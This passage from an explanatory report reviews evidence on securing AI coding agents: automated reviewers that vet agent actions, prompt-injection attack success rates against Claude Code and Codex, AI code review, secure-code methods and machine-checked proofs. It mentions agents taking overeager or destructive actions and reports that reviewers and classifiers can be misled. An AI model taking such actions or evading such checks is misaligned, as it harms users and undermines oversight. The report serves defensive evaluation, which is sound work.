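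*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar check for Codex that works with the sandbox. In an illustrative 10,000 actions from internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections, so the user had to step in three times instead of 720.

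On invented test cases, the reviewer stopped 90.3% of overeager actions. It stopped 99.3% of actions caused by three kinds of prompt injection, but the rate falls to 90.2% when other kinds, such as destructive deletions, are included. The researchers say most of the missed cases were not serious. They also found ways to mislead the reviewer and do not present it as a guarantee. They did not test how many of the same actions people would have stopped.

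Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to compare agents with and without an automated check. The firm ran 72 prompt injection attacks ten times each against Claude Code and Codex.

| Product and model | Attacks that succeeded with no check | Attacks that succeeded with the automated check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, recent Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

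Anthropic's models resisted nearly every attack without auto mode, although Anthropic presents this result as a success for auto mode. If the 0.09% covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so the drop to zero could be due to chance. The Codex result is better evidence that such checks work, because OpenAI's reviewer stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would have succeeded. The attacks had been tuned against an older Claude model, so comparisons between the two companies are less reliable than comparisons within each row. OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer.

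### AI review before code is merged

Automated checks monitor what an agent does on the user's computer, and AI reviewers read the code it produces. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) announced a product in which several agents read each pull request, try to rule out false alarms and post comments. A person still decides whether to approve the change. At Anthropic, the share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, although they can ignore a bad comment without marking it. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25, so a team with 100 pull requests a week would pay roughly $2,000 a week.

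The rise to 54% compares Anthropic with itself before it used the tool, but it counts comments, and Anthropic did not report whether fewer bugs then reached users. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. It also reports that fewer merged changes later needed a bug fix, which is the outcome that matters, but gives no numbers. OpenAI tuned the reviewer to raise few false alarms and accepted that it would miss more bugs, because developers stop using a noisy tool. Facebook's experience with static analysis supports that choice. However, a team may take a review with no comments as proof that a change is safe, which the researchers call a serious risk.

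Those figures cover bugs of all kinds. Both companies also sell security scanners. According to OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview*, its scanner examined 1.2 million commits in 30 days and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. OpenAI says false alarms fell by more than half during testing, but not from what level. Anthropic's *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026) describes a scanner that suggests repairs for a person to approve. It also reports that Anthropic's team used Claude Opus 4.6 to find over 500 vulnerabilities in open-source software, but gives no false alarm rate.

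The most useful independent test is *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave AI agents each of 265 real changes that had introduced a vulnerability into projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL, without telling them what was wrong. An agent got credit only if it explained the actual cause. Another model judged the explanations, and a second judge agreed with it 96.9% of the time.

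| Agent | Vulnerabilities found | Found in the agent's first comment | Cost per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | 46–56% | $3.20 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 76.2% | 45–57% | $0.60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 47–55% | $0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8% | 44–46% | $0.74 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex Security | 47.5% | 39–42% | $3.74 |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | 20–27% | $3.33 |

The projects had merged all of these changes, so the flaws in them had got past the developers' own checks. The best agents found about three-quarters of those flaws. Claude Opus 5.5 took 1.4 minutes per change, a negligible delay compared with the hours or days a pull request can wait for a person.

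Specialized security tools did not reliably help. OpenAI's Codex Security found fewer flaws than the same model did in ordinary Codex, mostly because it more often reported no flaws at all. Anthropic's security tool raised the share of flaws that Claude Opus 5.5 found by 7.7 percentage points, at about ten times the cost.

In 68% of the cases where an agent missed a flaw, it had commented on a file that contained the flaw but given a different explanation. Such a comment might lead a developer to the real problem or to fix something else. The agents found about half of the logic errors and nearly three-quarters of the memory errors. Permission checks fail through logic errors, so AI reviewers are weaker on the kind of flaw that matters most in agent products, much as human reviewers were at Chromium OS.

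Yang and colleagues did not measure false alarms. A small test in *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) suggests that false alarms can cause needless changes when another agent acts on the review comments. Two Claude models tried to fix pull requests with and without GitHub Copilot's code review. The review did not significantly change how often they fixed 24 defective pull requests. On five clean ones, it led them to edit the code needlessly in 12 of 15 runs. The defects were violations of coding rules, and the paper's purpose was to show that a rival method of feedback works better.

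The formula for open vulnerabilities gives a rough estimate of how much an AI reviewer could help the team that makes 100 changes a week and lets one flaw escape. If the reviewer caught three-quarters of the escaping flaws and the team repaired all of them, the team could make four times as many changes and still let only one flaw escape each week. If developers acted on only half of the correct warnings, it could make about 1.6 times as many. Both figures are probably optimistic, because the test used flaws that somebody later found, and undiscovered flaws may be harder to catch. They also assume that human reviewers read as carefully as before.

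### Helping agents to write safer code

A reviewer's comment fixes one change, but ideally the agent would also avoid the same mistake later. *PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do. The researchers ran Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code, all on the same Qwen model, on Python tasks that the agents often got wrong. When an agent's code failed a security test, they showed it the failure and asked for a repair, which succeeded 85.7% of the time. In a new session, the agents made the same type of mistake in 26.7% of attempts, compared with 27.5% for agents that had never seen the earlier failure.

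The agents could write the secure version, but they didn't reliably apply what a repair had shown them to later tasks. When the repair was still in the conversation, mistakes on a variant of the same task fell from 36.7% to 13.9%. Even with the repair still in the conversation, it didn't help on a different task with the same type of flaw. No agent saved a note about the repair unprompted. When asked to, they mostly did, but nearly half of the notes were about details of the task just finished.

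The researchers also gave the agents security advice before the task, without an earlier failure.

| Advice | Attempts with the flaw |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| A one-line reminder about security | 25.3% |
| All 218 principles from a well-known published guide | 24.2% |
| Only the relevant published principles | 23.3% |
| The relevant principle, rewritten for that kind of code | 16.7% |
| Instructions on what this task's code must check | 6.9% |

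The differences in the first four rows could be chance. The method in the last row isn't practical, because somebody would have to know about each flaw in advance. The researchers therefore built PRECEPT, which automates the method in the second-to-last row. It starts from the published principles and rewrites them for the kind of code involved, based on where the agent fails on practice tasks. It keeps a new version only if fresh runs produce more secure code and almost as much working code.

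With PRECEPT, agents repeated a type of flaw in 11.5% of attempts, compared with 15.0% when they relied on their own notes. On new kinds of task, 97% to 98.5% of their working code was secure, up from about 80%, and they produced working code at least as often as before. This is the best evidence so far for a method that makes agents' code safer without reducing how much work they finish. But the tasks came from benchmarks with ready-made security tests, and the results may differ in a large old program or with a stronger model.

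Another approach is to check and repair code as soon as the agent writes it. Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, had four Claude models write Python programs from 26 descriptions that tend to produce vulnerable code. A second model looked for flaws and sent its findings, with background on each type of weakness, to the first model, which then repaired the code. Warnings from two static analysis tools fell by 42% on average. They fell by 57% when the first model also saw those tools' warnings, but that partly tested whether it could clear warnings it had just read.

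The repairs introduced at least one new kind of warning in 15% to 22% of cases. The gain was smallest (9%) for Claude Opus 4.8, whose first drafts had the fewest warnings, so the benefit may shrink as models improve. Surikov did not measure how long the extra steps took. The pipeline checked that the repaired code was valid Python, but a repair could have removed a warning by removing a feature.

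### Machine-checked proofs

Tests and reviewers can miss a flaw, whereas a proof rules out a kind of flaw completely, within its assumptions. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with its partner Theorem. A program can verify every step of these proofs. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it found. Such work used to take people years. The proofs for seL4, a small operating system core, took 20 person-years.

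This is evidence that proofs now take much less work to produce. Nobody has yet compared the number of attacks on proved and unproved libraries. Each proof also covers only what it states. For example, one proof shows only that certain test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error if they run one task at a time and their input stays below a set size.

For agent products, proofs of this kind could secure the underlying libraries and perhaps the code that applies permission rules. Somebody would first have to specify exactly what the rules should allow, a step many of OpenClaw's developers got wrong. Prompt injection is harder to prevent this way because it can succeed even when the code has no mistakes. A product that changes daily would also need new proofs whenever a change affects an old one, which is practical only if models can write them reliably and quickly.

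### Release channels, staged launches and advisories

Vendors can also control who gets a change and when. There are good arguments for several ways of doing this, but no vendor of an agent product seems to have published a measurement of their effect on security.

A slower release channel gives cautious companies time to hear about problems, but Claude Code's stable channel also delays security fixes. An agent vendor could ship fixes without new features, as Mozilla did for its extended-support line, but it would then have to maintain two versions of a product that changes quickly.

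In a staged launch, a change reaches a small share of users first, which limits how many people are exposed and lets the vendor stop the rollout if something breaks. Early users rarely notice a loose permission check, though, so this stage improves security mainly if researchers or AI scanners examine the new version before everyone has it.

Administrators can subscribe to a project's security advisories on GitHub, but this helps only if the vendor publishes them. Subscribers would have received no notice of the 12 Codex fixes from the spring. A minimum-version rule is more forceful because it stops old copies from running. Most agents depend on a model that the vendor hosts, so the vendor could refuse connections from dangerously old versions, which a browser maker can't easily do. Applying the rule to every fix would amount to forcing updates, and companies that test new versions first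 would object. A vendor could measure whether advisories work by comparing how quickly companies install equally serious fixes with and without them.

No AI company seems to have reported holding back an agent feature for security and then measuring whether users were better off. The closest case is Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic offered as an option in March 2026 and made the default on most plans from August 14. During the months of testing in between, the safety organization Apollo Research attacked its classifier and Anthropic strengthened it. On a set of attacks Anthropic had not seen, the new version stopped about half of those the old version had missed and let through about 2% of those the old version had stopped. Overall, the share of attacks missed fell from 12% to 7%.

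The testing clearly improved the classifier, but that improvement doesn't show that waiting protected users. By Anthropic's own figures, the people who kept approving prompts by hand in those months had weaker protection. Anthropic delayed the change further for Enterprise customers to give their administrators time to review it. Anthropic could use those customers as a comparison group and check whether serious unintended harm decreased more on the plans that switched in August than among the customers still waiting.
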